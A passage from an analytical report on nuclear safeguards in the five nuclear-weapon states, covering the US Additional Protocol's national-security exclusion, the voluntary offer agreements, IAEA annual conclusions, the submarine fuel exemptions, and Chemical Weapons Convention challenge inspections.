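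Under one of the understandings, the United States will carry out the protocol in line with the principles of the Brill letter. Article 1.b permits withholding but does not require it, so a president could allow sampling at an old weapons plant without breaching the protocol, but would be departing from the terms on which the Senate gave its consent. Another understanding gives Congress 60 days to disapprove additions to the declaration. The president must also tell Congress about any location removed from the declaration because of its direct national security significance, and explain why. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the government did not need to send the conditions and understandings to the IAEA, because they concern relations between the Senate and the president.

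The Defense and Energy departments carried out ten vulnerability assessments at Department of Energy facilities in 1999 and 2000, but by 2004 the assumptions behind them no longer held. In an estimate published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Congressional Budget Office expected the Department of Energy to need about 50 assessments at 35 sites. Each would occupy around ten engineers for a week and cost about $220,000. The Department of Defense would assess other sites that did work for it, at a cost of $5 million to $15 million a year.

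The budget office expected the protocol to cost American agencies a total of $10 million to $15 million a year after the initial preparations, mostly to protect national security and company secrets. That is roughly 40 to 60 times the amount it expected the IAEA to spend on its extra inspections in the United States, about $240,000 a year.

The protocol also needed a law to implement it, because the government could not otherwise make all the companies involved report their activities or admit inspectors. Under the bill that the administration sent to Congress in 2003, as Hirsch describes it, the government would need the owner's consent or a search warrant before a visit if the Constitution required it. This rule mattered mainly for private companies, since the government owns the weapons laboratories. The bill also set a penalty of up to five years in prison for wilfully failing to report,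 and exempted the reported information from release under the Freedom of Information Act.

That bill lapsed, and Congress passed an implementing act in December 2006, now in Title 22 of the US Code from section 8101. The act forbids the government to declare to the IAEA, or open to inspection under the protocol, any current or former Defense or Energy department site that has direct national security significance. The act therefore requires the United States to exclude sites that the protocol only allows it to exclude. Officials still have to decide which sites qualify.

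### A civil project inside a weapons laboratory

Suppose a team at a weapons laboratory is developing a new way to make fuel for civil power reactors. The government pays for the work, none of it is classified, and the team uses no nuclear material. Under Article 2.a(i), the United States should give a general description of the project and declare its location.

Whether it does so may depend on what other work is done nearby. Brooks said the Department of Energy would leave an activity out of the declaration if it could not allow a visit because of the activity itself, its location or another agency's security interests. If inspectors could reach the fuel team only by walking past weapons designers, the department might leave the project out, and the IAEA would not learn of it from the declaration. If the laboratory could close some doors and take the inspectors in by another route, the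 department could declare the project and rely on managed access.

Declaring the project would not open it to routine visits. The IAEA could visit only if written answers had failed to resolve a question about the declaration. Before the inspectors arrived, staff could clear desks, cover equipment and log off computers, and escorts would stay with the inspectors throughout. If the Department of Defense noticed a risk during the visit, it could invoke the exclusion and stop the inspectors from going further.

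The Senate Foreign Relations Committee uses almost the same case to explain the purpose of Article 1.c. In 2004, the Department of Energy was planning to rehearse such a case in an exercise at a weapons laboratory. The case shows that managed access can lead to more openness. Without Article 1.c, a laboratory worried about its secrets would often have to choose between leaving a civil project out and admitting inspectors with too little protection, and would probably leave more projects out.

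### Sampling at a former weapons plant

Suppose the IAEA asks to take soil samples at Rocky Flats, the former weapons site in Colorado where inspectors used to check stored plutonium. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, a question about the state's declaration would be enough to justify the request under Article 5.c, and a state that could not admit inspectors would have to look for an alternative.

Under the American reading, the IAEA would struggle to justify a request to take samples at a weapons plant, because traces of plutonium there would not contradict a declaration that covers only civil activities. If the IAEA asked anyway, the United States would refuse, because the Brill letter rules out sampling at every current or former weapons production site. The government would not have to offer a neighbouring location instead. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, invoking the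 exclusion exempts the United States from the protocol's requirements, including the duty to look for an alternative.

Hirsch reports that after the IAEA gained access to an Iranian workshop in 2003, its samples contained traces of uranium enriched to as much as 70 percent. Esper argued that sampling in the United States could similarly expose secret activities while giving the IAEA little information it needed, since everyone expects a nuclear-weapon state to have such activities.

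His argument is strong for a working weapons plant but weaker for one that closed long ago, although old residues might still reveal something about how the United States made its warheads. The committee asked why a blanket refusal was wiser than judging each request separately, but the administration's answer was also deleted.

### Is it an exemption for inconvenience?

Brooks assured senators that the exclusion was "not a national-inconvenience exemption", nor one for people who disliked filling out forms. Hirsch similarly argues from the wording that the basic rule in Article 1.b is that the United States applies the protocol, so the exception should not be read so broadly that it makes the rule meaningless.

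The government's plans gave Brooks some support, because a government that wanted to use the exclusion to avoid paperwork would be unlikely to prepare for hundreds of entries. Brooks expected the Department of Energy to declare items numbering in the low hundreds, and nearly all of its major laboratories and facilities to be affected. The State Department estimated that about 1,775 American sites might come under the protocol, though about 1,000 of these were abandoned uranium mines.

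Other statements to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee suggest that the exclusion would be used more broadly. Brooks himself said that his department would leave out anything it could not open "for whatever reason", a wider category than national security. The Department of Defense planned to exclude all its facilities as a class. Esper promised "liberal use" of the exclusion and managed access. Brill reserved the right to exclude activities at civil sites, and the administration's explanation of that statement is also missing from the public record.

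An outsider would have great difficulty finding out whether officials had abused the exclusion, though none of this proves that they have. In the American view, the IAEA has no right even to ask the reason for an exclusion. The Senate's understandings require the president to tell Congress about locations added to or removed from the declaration, but not about those that officials never included. Congress therefore has a regular way to check whether the declaration includes too much, but no comparable way to check whether it leaves too much out.

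American self-interest may be the best safeguard against overuse of the exclusion. The United States accepted the protocol to persuade other countries to do the same, and a nearly empty declaration would undermine that effort. But this pressure is limited because the IAEA has to keep declarations confidential, so other governments cannot simply read the American one and judge whether it is sparse.

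### The first declaration

The protocol entered into force on 6 January 2009. That May, President Barack Obama sent Congress the draft of the first American declaration, and the Government Printing Office published it on its website by mistake. The draft, more than 260 pages long, described hundreds of civil nuclear sites and activities, including programmes at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The government had therefore not excluded the three weapons laboratories entirely.

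In 2004 the administration had asked Congress to keep this kind of information from the public. Peter Lichtenbaum, an assistant secretary of commerce, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that there were "many risks" in releasing the names and activities of commercial sites. The mistake gave outsiders a rare look at what the United States was willing to declare at its weapons laboratories, but they still could not tell which unclassified projects the government had left out, or why.

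## What do the other four nuclear-weapon states offer, and how much is inspected in all five?

The United States and the United Kingdom offer nearly all of their civil nuclear industry for inspection and exclude what concerns national security. In 1985 the Soviet Union offered only the facilities it chose to name, so it needed no exclusion to keep inspectors out of a weapons laboratory. This difference in the treaty texts has mattered little in practice. In 2024 the IAEA had ten facilities under safeguards across all five nuclear-weapon states, and only one was American.

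### Britain's single ground for exclusion

The United Kingdom was the first nuclear-weapon state to have a voluntary offer agreement, according to *BREXATOM* (2019), a paper on Britain's departure from Euratom. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, runs its own inspections of civil nuclear material in its member countries, so it signed the agreement along with Britain and the IAEA in September 1976. The agreement took effect in August 1978.

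Article 1(a), quoted in the UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017), opened nuclear material in British "facilities or parts thereof" to safeguards, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". The phrase "or parts thereof" allowed Britain to offer a plant but close some of its rooms to inspectors. In a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1985), the energy minister Alastair Goodlad said the negotiators had recognised that certain areas of some facilities would be exempt from routine inspection for national security reasons. The United States later did something similar at the Westinghouse fuel factory.

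Britain left Euratom when it left the European Union, and a new agreement between Britain and the IAEA replaced the three-party one at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020. The new text, published in the IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021), keeps the old exclusion. The British government draws up a Facilities List, and the IAEA designates which of the listed facilities will be under full safeguards.

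The British agreement is stricter than the American one about removals. The United States can take a facility off its list as it sees fit. Britain may also remove a facility "at any time", but Article 1(b) allows this only for national security reasons. Article 14 applies the same test to nuclear material that Britain wants to withdraw from safeguards.

This test would be hard to enforce. Britain must give advance notice, but neither article requires it to explain the security reason, defines national security, or specifies who decides what qualifies. Under Article 22 the IAEA could take a dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision would bind both sides, but they would probably be reluctant to rule that a government had misjudged its own security.

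Two other rules limit withdrawals more firmly. A British government answer in Hansard (1983) said that Britain could not withdraw material that a supplier country had sold for civil use only. Article 23 of the present agreement also sets a minimum for the material under safeguards in Britain. The agreement suspends IAEA safeguards under any other British agreements that require them, for instance as a condition of buying nuclear material, but the material under safeguards must always at least match, in amount and composition, what those agreements would have covered.

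In the 1983 answer in Hansard, the British government also acknowledged that the arrangement was meant to provide commercial reassurance, not to assure other governments that Britain's civil material would stay out of defence use. The American offer had the same commercial aim, and the preamble to the new British agreement repeats it.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sends the IAEA accounting reports and basic design information for every facility offered for safeguards, according to ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement*. The IAEA therefore has accounts for British plants that it does not inspect. In the United States, only the plants that the IAEA has selected have to send such reports.

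### Russia's "act of good will"

Russia still uses the agreement that the Soviet Union signed in February 1985. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985) calls the offer "an act of good will" in its preamble. The Soviet Union offered "some of its peaceful nuclear facilities", namely several power stations and research reactors. Under Article 1, the government gives the IAEA a list of the facilities it has designated and may add or remove entries "as it deems appropriate". The IAEA then selects facilities from the list.

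The last part resembles the American agreement, but the American agreement starts with "all facilities" and excludes some, so the IAEA can at least argue that a civil plant missing from the list belongs on it. The Soviet agreement covers only the facilities the government names. Its Articles 1 and 2 do not mention national security because they make no general promise that would need an exception.

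Withdrawal is equally simple. If the IAEA has selected a research reactor and the Russian government wants to use the reactor's enriched uranium fuel for military work, the government notifies the IAEA under Article 12, and safeguards end on the material named in the notice. The government does not have to give a reason. However, the agreement sets the same minimum as the British one, so Russia could not withdraw so much material that it fell short of what its other safeguards agreements required.

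The IAEA would also have a weaker remedy in a dispute with Russia than in one with Britain or the United States. Either party to the British and US agreements can insist on arbitration. Under Article 21 of the Soviet agreement, a dispute goes to a tribunal only "where the parties agree", so Russia could prevent arbitration by declining it.

The Soviet Union meant its agreement to help the IAEA as well as to encourage other states to join the NPT. Under Article 3, the IAEA is to use its inspections of Soviet reactors to develop and improve its techniques. Under the preamble, it should also spend no more on the agreement than the agreement's purpose requires. Both provisions suit an arrangement that needs only a few inspections.

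### China and France

According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China offered in 1985 to voluntarily place civilian facilities under safeguards. It had joined the IAEA a year earlier and had not yet joined the NPT. The resulting agreement took effect in September 1989, according to the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989). As in Russia, the government chooses which facilities to submit, and by 2004 it had submitted nine.

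France told the 2022 NPT review conference that Euratom inspects every French facility with civil nuclear material and that the IAEA also applies safeguards at certain fuel-cycle plants, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of nuclear policy. In 2024, 17 French facilities were open to regular IAEA inspection, and the IAEA selected three of them. The 17 facilities contained 38 material balance areas, the zones for which an operator keeps a separate account of nuclear material.

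Euratom inspectors check the civil accounts of the whole French nuclear industry, but Euratom is an organisation of European states, including France. A government in Asia or Latin America that wanted the IAEA's own findings would get them for only three French plants.

The IAEA's yearly conclusion on the five states mentions material withdrawn "as provided for in the agreements", which suggests that France and China, like the other three, can withdraw material after offering it.

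### Additional Protocols that look abroad

Britain did not follow the United States in accepting the whole text of the Model Additional Protocol. The version it signed in 2018, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018), mainly covers British dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states:

- Britain declares government-backed fuel-cycle research if it is "for or in co-operation with, or otherwise relevant to" such a state.
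- It declares factories that make key nuclear equipment if their work has links with fuel-cycle operations in such a state.
- It declares uranium mines and processing plants if they produce for such a state.
- It reports exports of specified equipment to such states, and larger shipments of uranium ore products to and from them.

A few duties concern Britain's own programme. The government must provide its general ten-year plans for the civil fuel cycle, and it may agree to supply operating information from facilities the IAEA has designated. But the British text omits the Model's requirement for a map of each nuclear site with a description of every building. That requirement was a response to Iraq's secret work at Tuwaitha. Britain can reasonably argue that a state allowed to have nuclear weapons does not need to hide them beside an inspected reactor.

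The narrower scope protects weapons laboratories without a special exclusion. Suppose a team at Aldermaston, where Britain designs its warheads, is developing fuel for civil reactors with government money and no foreign partner. Britain does not have to declare the work as a research project unless it is relevant to a non-nuclear-weapon state in some other way. The United States would have to declare the same project at one of its laboratories or exclude it under Article 1.b.

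Visits work in a similar way. The British protocol allows complementary access to places inside designated facilities, to declared research sites and factories, and to certain other locations. Article 5.c lets the IAEA name "any location" for environmental sampling and makes no exception for weapons sites. However, Article 4 permits this sampling only where it will help the IAEA detect undeclared nuclear material and activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state. Soil from Aldermaston would rarely meet this condition, though it might if inspectors had found traces of plutonium in another country and wanted to know whether they had come from Britain.

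Even then, Britain could say it was unable to provide access, but it would have to make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA at an adjacent location or by other means. The United States says it has no such duty once it invokes its exclusion, and the Brill letter rules out sampling at weapons production sites. Britain's protocol therefore gives the IAEA slightly more scope to make a request about a weapons site, but far less information about domestic research.

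Managed access in Britain also has a different legal basis. Article 7 of the British protocol lists the same grounds for restricting access as the American one, but Article 1 has no equivalent of the American Article 1.c, so national security is not a separate ground. The protection for information useful in making bombs would still cover most warhead secrets. Britain could perhaps also rely on a broader exclusion in its main agreement, because Article 1 of the protocol carries over that agreement's terms where they are relevant and compatible with the protocol.

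The French, Russian and Chinese protocols also concentrate on dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace reports that the French protocol allows limited complementary access, while the Russian and Chinese protocols allow none. Russia and China give the IAEA information, but their protocols give inspectors no right to check it on site. The United States is the most open of the five to complementary access and was the first to host such a visit, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024).

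### The five offers and what the IAEA selected

The table shows the terms of each offer and the facilities under safeguards in 2024. The figures for facilities on offer come from different years and do not all count the same thing.

| State | What it offers | Withdrawal from safeguards | Visits under the Additional Protocol | Facilities on offer | Under safeguards in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
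| United States | Facilities not associated with activities of direct national security significance | On notice, no reason needed | Yes, unless the United States invokes Article 1.b | 278 entries (about 2017–18) | 1 storage facility |
| United Kingdom | Civil facilities or parts of them, with exclusions for national security only | On notice, for national security reasons | Limited | All civil facilities | 1 enrichment plant, 2 storage facilities |
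| France | Facilities that France chooses | Allowed | Limited | 17 (2024) | 1 fuel fabrication plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant |
| Russia | Peaceful facilities that Russia designates | On notice, no reason needed | None | Several power stations and research reactors (1985 offer) | 1 storage facility |
| China | Civilian facilities that China chooses | Allowed | None | 9 (2004) | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant |

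The ten facilities in the last column come from the IAEA's annual report for 2024, as the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace summarises it. The annual report for 2022 listed the same number and types of facility in each of the five states. The IAEA says its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The ten facilities in the nuclear-weapon states made up less than one percent of these places.

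India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT. The 2024 report lists 16 facilities under safeguards in India and ten in Pakistan, compared with ten in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states combined.

The IAEA has mostly picked plants that handle sensitive material. Only one of the ten is a reactor. Three are enrichment plants, and one is the French reprocessing plant at La Hague, which separates plutonium from used fuel. This follows a rule in both the British and Soviet agreements that the IAEA should concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle that could most readily yield material for a bomb.

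The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections in each nuclear-weapon state, but France and Britain publish some figures. In France, inspectors made ten visits in 2024 and spent 61 person-days at the three selected plants. ONR counted 37 IAEA inspections in Britain in the period covered by its 2024 safeguards report.

The gap between what is offered and what is inspected is widest in the United States. The IAEA inspects one of the 278 US entries, of which 249 are the NRC's and 29 are the Department of Energy's. That share is very small even if we exclude the listed reactors that nobody had started to build.

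That facility, the K-Area plutonium vault at Savannah River, also has little to do with commercial competition. Since President Clinton's promise of 1993, IAEA inspections in the United States have centred on military material that the government wanted to place under safeguards, and this was still true in 2024.

This means the American offer does little to show that commercial competitors bear equal burdens. The IAEA now inspects enrichment plants in Britain, France and China but none in the United States, although Urenco's plant in New Mexico is on the list of facilities the United States has offered. Inspecting a plutonium vault does not reassure foreign companies, because they have no competing business.

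### What the IAEA concludes each year

Each year the IAEA publishes a conclusion on the five states as a group. For 2024 it was a single sentence, quoted by the IAEA in its summary of the year's results, and each part of it narrows the claim:

- "Nuclear material" leaves out tritium, equipment, and research that uses no nuclear material.
- "In selected facilities" restricts the conclusion to places that the state offered and the IAEA then chose. It does not apply to a civil plant that the IAEA left unselected, or to any part of the weapons complex outside the list.
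- "To which safeguards had been applied" restricts it again, to material that was actually under safeguards. The IAEA draws no conclusion about what a state did with other material.
- "Remained in peaceful activities" is the main positive finding.
- "Or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements" allows for the alternative. If a state took material out and gave proper notice, the conclusion is still true, whatever the state did with the material afterwards.

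The last part means that the conclusion does not rule out the use of civil material in warheads. If Russia notified the IAEA that it was removing all the uranium from its one inspected storage facility for military use, and followed the agreement in doing so, the IAEA could still draw the same conclusion in the same words at the end of the year.

The conclusion also rests on negative evidence, namely that the IAEA "found no indication of the undeclared withdrawal from safeguards" of material it was monitoring. This finding is useful because a state that secretly removed plutonium from an inspected vault would risk being caught. But a nuclear-weapon state has little reason to remove material secretly when it can do so openly.

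In some years the IAEA has given a little more detail. In its statement for 2022, quoted by Hiroshima for Global Peace, it added that there had been no withdrawals from the selected facilities in France, Russia and the United Kingdom. By naming only three states, the IAEA implied that material had left safeguards in the other two, the United States and China. Such withdrawals need not be military, since sending enriched uranium from an inspected plant to a power station outside safeguards might count as one. The IAEA's sentence did not give the quantities or destinations.

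The IAEA's conclusion for the nuclear-weapon states covered only material in facilities it had selected, which is less than it concluded for other countries. For 75 non-nuclear-weapon states, it concluded that "all nuclear material" had remained in peaceful activities in 2024. It draws this "broader conclusion" only when it has also looked for undeclared material and activities and found no sign of them. For another 92 states with comprehensive agreements, it could vouch only for the material they had declared.

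The IAEA drew a firmer conclusion for India, Israel and Pakistan than for the five. It found that the material and facilities under safeguards in those three states had remained in peaceful activities, whereas its conclusion for the five allowed for material having been withdrawn from safeguards. Inspectors never see large areas of nuclear work in the three states either, but what those states place under safeguards is expected to stay in peaceful use.

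The IAEA's board discussed the results for 2025 in June 2026. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), the number of states with the broader conclusion was again 75. The five nuclear-weapon states cannot receive this conclusion under their present agreements, because the IAEA has no authority to look for undeclared material across their territory.

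### The complaint about unequal treatment

Many non-nuclear-weapon states regard this system as unfair because they must open all their nuclear material to inspection, while the states with the most dangerous programmes choose what to show. In 1967 the voluntary offers were meant to ease this complaint, but it has continued in two main versions.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 120 mostly developing countries, wants the five to accept comprehensive safeguards. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace reports that the group repeated this demand in 2025, at the last preparatory meeting before the 2026 NPT review conference. Taken literally, the demand would require the five to disarm, because a comprehensive agreement is meant to verify that no nuclear material goes into weapons, and a state that still made warheads could not meet that condition.

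The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a smaller group that includes Japan and Germany, has asked for less. In a 2013 working paper, it called on the five states to let the IAEA apply safeguards at more of their facilities. The additional facilities would be civil, so this would not interfere with the states' weapons programmes.

The 2010 review conference tried to satisfy both sides. Action 30 of its final document called for wider safeguards at peaceful facilities in the five states, as far as the IAEA's resources allowed, but put off universal comprehensive safeguards until after "the complete elimination of nuclear weapons". The 2015 and 2022 review conferences failed to adopt a final document, so neither produced an agreed text that went further.

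Inequality also affects what other states are willing to accept. Brazil cited Action 30 in 2025 when it argued that the Additional Protocol must remain voluntary. Iran said it was unacceptable to ask non-nuclear-weapon states for more than their comprehensive agreements require. Indonesia, which has an Additional Protocol in force, objected to exempting any material or facilities from safeguards under such protocols. The exemptions of the five nuclear-weapon states give these governments an argument that is hard to rebut, though they also have other reasons for their positions. Iran in particular has been in a long dispute with inspectors.

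The European Union, which includes France, by contrast supports a joint working paper, presented at the 2026 review conference, that calls on every state still without a comprehensive agreement or an Additional Protocol to adopt them. Most of the new obligations would fall on non-nuclear-weapon states. In June 2026, *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife* (Hossain, 2026) reported that progress on non-proliferation had stalled.

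The one military exemption for non-nuclear-weapon states lets them take nuclear material out of normal safeguards to fuel submarines, because the NPT forbids them weapons but not naval reactors. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and Britain, is negotiating the terms with the IAEA. It has promised measures that would let the IAEA keep meeting its technical objectives throughout the life of the submarines. Both Australia and Britain can keep military secrets, but Britain can withdraw material from safeguards for its own submarines by giving notice, while Australia has to work out with the inspectors how they will maintain confidence in material they cannot routinely see.

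### The reply: high costs and little to find

Defenders of the present system argue that more inspections in the five states would cost a lot and reveal little. It would indeed be expensive for the IAEA to inspect everything, as Brookhaven's 1996 estimate showed.

The smaller request would require far fewer resources. Inspectors spent an average of about 20 person-days at each of the three selected French plants in 2024. If other plants took a similar amount of time, the IAEA could add ten facilities for around 200 person-days a year. Some would need more, and preparing a plant for its first inspections takes extra work, but the total would still be small beside the 35,000 person-days in the Brookhaven estimate. The demand on IAEA resources is therefore a good argument against comprehensive coverage but a weaker one against adding a few commercial plants.

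The second part of the reply, that inspectors would find little, applies to both requests. The IAEA now plans much of its work by assessing how a state could obtain material for a bomb and how long each route would take. It gives the most attention to routes that could be completed within two years and those that involve sensitive material. By June 2025 it had used the latest version of this method for 45 states, all non-nuclear-weapon states with the broader conclusion. The IAEA said it would consider the states with voluntary offers after it had adapted the method for other countries with comprehensive agreements.

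That order makes sense, because the method has no obvious use in a country that already has hundreds or thousands of warheads. The IAEA has had to introduce it without a larger safeguards budget, so it has reason to use its inspector-days in non-nuclear-weapon states, where they might give early warning of a first bomb.

Yet inspectors would find little mainly because the five states have promised so little. Critics object not only to the lack of inspections but also to the lack of promises, which the argument about cost does not address.

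## How have other inspection regimes dealt with secret military sites?

Under its Additional Protocol, the United States alone decides what to withhold, without having to offer inspectors anything in return. Other regimes require more of states that want to keep secrets. Non-nuclear-weapon states that want to use nuclear material to fuel submarines must agree terms with the IAEA. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must let inspectors into military sites but may cover equipment and papers. In the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a machine that would measure secret weapon components and show inspectors only a yes-or-no result.

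### Submarine fuel: paragraph 14

The exemption that lets non-nuclear-weapon states fuel submarines comes from paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements.

The state must first tell the IAEA about the activity and make clear that it has not promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes, and that the material will not go into nuclear explosives while safeguards are off. It then makes an arrangement with the IAEA that identifies, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. During that time, the state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and of any exports of it. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

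The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedures and reporting, and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The IAEA can therefore withhold its agreement until it is promised better reports, but it cannot veto a submarine or ask how the submarine's reactor works.

Safeguards are weakest while the fuel is on board a submarine. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and one reactor holds enough for several bombs. In April 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said inspectors needed a technical way to confirm that the material loaded at departure was still there, unchanged, when a submarine returned to port. Paragraph 14 does not require such a check, so each state has to negotiate one with the IAEA.

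Australia's negotiations arose from AUKUS, the 2021 pact under which Britain and the United States are helping it acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines. In June 2026 the three partners told the IAEA's board that the talks "remain ongoing" (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026). The two sides had met in Australia in March and were discussing how to divide the new facilities into accounting zones and how inspectors would approach the sites. Inspectors had already made complementary access visits and taken environmental samples at places connected with the programme.

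The partners promised that the IAEA would be able to confirm that Australia had not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities, or conducted undeclared nuclear activities. That is much more than paragraph 14 requires, but the promise's value will depend on what the final arrangement lets inspectors do once a reactor is inside a submarine.

Brazil has been negotiating for longer. It told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to negotiate special procedures for submarine fuel (IAEA 2024), and Brazil (2022) reported that it submitted its first proposal the following May. The legal basis is Article 13 of Brazil and Argentina's agreement with the IAEA and ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency. Grossi said in April 2026 that Australia and Brazil were both still going through the process. Brazil enriches its own uranium, while Australia will receive its reactor fuel from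 its partners, so it is harder for Brazil and the IAEA to settle where in fuel production the special procedures should begin.

South Korea joined them in 2026. By September it had told the IAEA that it wanted to begin consultations under Article 14 of its own safeguards agreement, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). In November the IAEA issued its first report on the submarine programme. The report confirmed that South Korea had met its reporting obligations, according to a South Korean official quoted in Jung's *IAEA gives positive assessment of S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026).

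### Who speaks for "the Agency"?

Paragraph 14 requires the agreement of "the Agency" without specifying whether that means the IAEA's staff or the governments on its board. This ambiguity has caused dispute since 2021.

At the IAEA board meeting on 18 November 2026, China's ambassador, Li Song, argued that the board and all member states should decide how the agency monitors South Korea's submarine fuel, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026). The US State Department replied that the IAEA already had the authority to negotiate such arrangements. The nuclear policy researcher Noah Mayhew writes that opponents of AUKUS had earlier asked for a special committee of the board to negotiate a model arrangement for all non-nuclear-weapon states.

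The AUKUS partners object to any outside role in the talks. In a June 2026 reply published by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, they warned that "attempted interference" would politicise the IAEA and set a harmful precedent. But they accept that the director general will send Australia's finished arrangement to the board "for appropriate action", a phrase that leaves open whether the board would vote on it or simply take note.

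China has an obvious strategic reason to obstruct its rivals' submarines, but its procedural point has some merit, because the first arrangement will be a precedent for every later one, including those for states that the AUKUS partners trust less than Australia. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, argues more broadly that exempting naval fuel and reactors from full safeguards creates a two-tier system among states that are supposed to be under the same rules.

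Even so, outsiders can learn and contest far more under paragraph 14 than under the American exclusion. Other governments know that Australia, Brazil and South Korea want exemptions and what the exemptions are for, and they can argue about the terms before any fuel leaves safeguards.

### Chemical weapons: inspectors inside the fence

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids every member to make, keep or use chemical weapons. It has no privileged group like the five nuclear-weapon states, so inspectors verify the same promise in the United States as in Belgium. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has about 100 inspectors, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari based on a database of arms control agreements.

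Most OPCW inspections are routine visits to declared sites. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, however, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection anywhere on that state's territory, including at undeclared sites, military bases and weapons laboratories. The accused state has no right to refuse. Only the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection, and to do so three-quarters of its members must decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in that vote.

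If a government accused the United States of making nerve agent in a building at Los Alamos, the convention's Verification Annex would set the following timetable:

- The United States would get at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reached the country.
- Within 12 hours of their arrival it would have to start recording every vehicle that left the site.
- The two sides would negotiate over the boundary of the area to inspect and over access to particular buildings. The United States would have to let the team inside the boundary named in the request within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.
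- The inspection could then last up to 84 hours, or longer if both sides agreed.

The United States could use managed access at the site to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention's examples of managed access, such as shrouding equipment and logging off computers, are much the same as those listed for the US Additional Protocol.

Under the annex, the host can also restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals listed in the convention or the products those chemicals break down into. Inspectors could then test a sample from a warhead workshop for nerve agent without learning what else the workshop handles.

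The host can also offer random selective access, in which it limits how many rooms inspectors may enter but lets them choose which ones. Suppose a building has 50 rooms and inspectors may pick five. If ten rooms contain evidence of a violation, the inspectors have about a 69 percent chance of entering at least one of those rooms. If only one room does, the chance falls to 10 percent. The method is therefore much more likely to detect a production line than a single hidden cabinet.

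The annex allows a state to take measures "necessary to protect national security", but not to conceal a violation. A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. If it covers a tank, for example, it has to find another way to show that the tank has nothing to do with the accusation. The US government reads the exclusion in its Additional Protocol as carrying no such duty.

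Under managed access, a state that was cheating could use the 108 hours to clean a room or move equipment within the site, and it could dispute what "every reasonable effort" requires. But inspectors would report any obstruction to the Executive Council, and a refusal to lift a cover would itself count as evidence.

### The American power to refuse

The United States had once wanted even stronger inspections. In 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty that would have allowed them "anytime, anywhere". Washington later retreated, partly because American military and intelligence agencies worried about foreign inspectors at their own secret sites.

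Congress went further in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Section 307 lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility if the president determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". A possible threat is therefore enough, and the section does not require the president to offer inspectors an alternative. The act also forbids sending samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad.

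The treaty and the statute therefore conflict. Article XXII of the convention prohibits reservations to its articles, and under general treaty law a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach. A president who refused a challenge inspection could comply with American law and still violate the convention. The United States has no such conflict over the Additional Protocol, because it negotiated the exclusion into the text and the IAEA signed it.

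Critics of the act warned that other governments would copy the refusal into their own laws. It is unclear whether any has. Copying it would add little, since a government determined to keep inspectors out could do so without a statute. The greater damage is probably diplomatic. If the United States demanded access to a Russian or Iranian military site, the other government could reply that section 307 lets the United States refuse the same demand.

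No president has had to make that choice over a challenge inspection, because no member requested one in the convention's first quarter-century. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states tend not to use challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. States also have more ordinary reasons not to request one. The accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and makes the accused look innocent.

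The lack of requests for challenge inspections makes it hard to judge their design. Governments and the OPCW have rehearsed them, but nobody knows how managed access would work at a weapons laboratory whose owner was hiding something. The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some cheating, though this is almost impossible to measure.

### The Trilateral Initiative: measuring what nobody may see

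If a nuclear weapons laboratory is accused of making nerve agent, staff can cover the nuclear secrets while inspectors look for chemicals. This does not work when inspectors need to measure the secret object itself. The United States, Russia and the IAEA began working on this problem in 1996.

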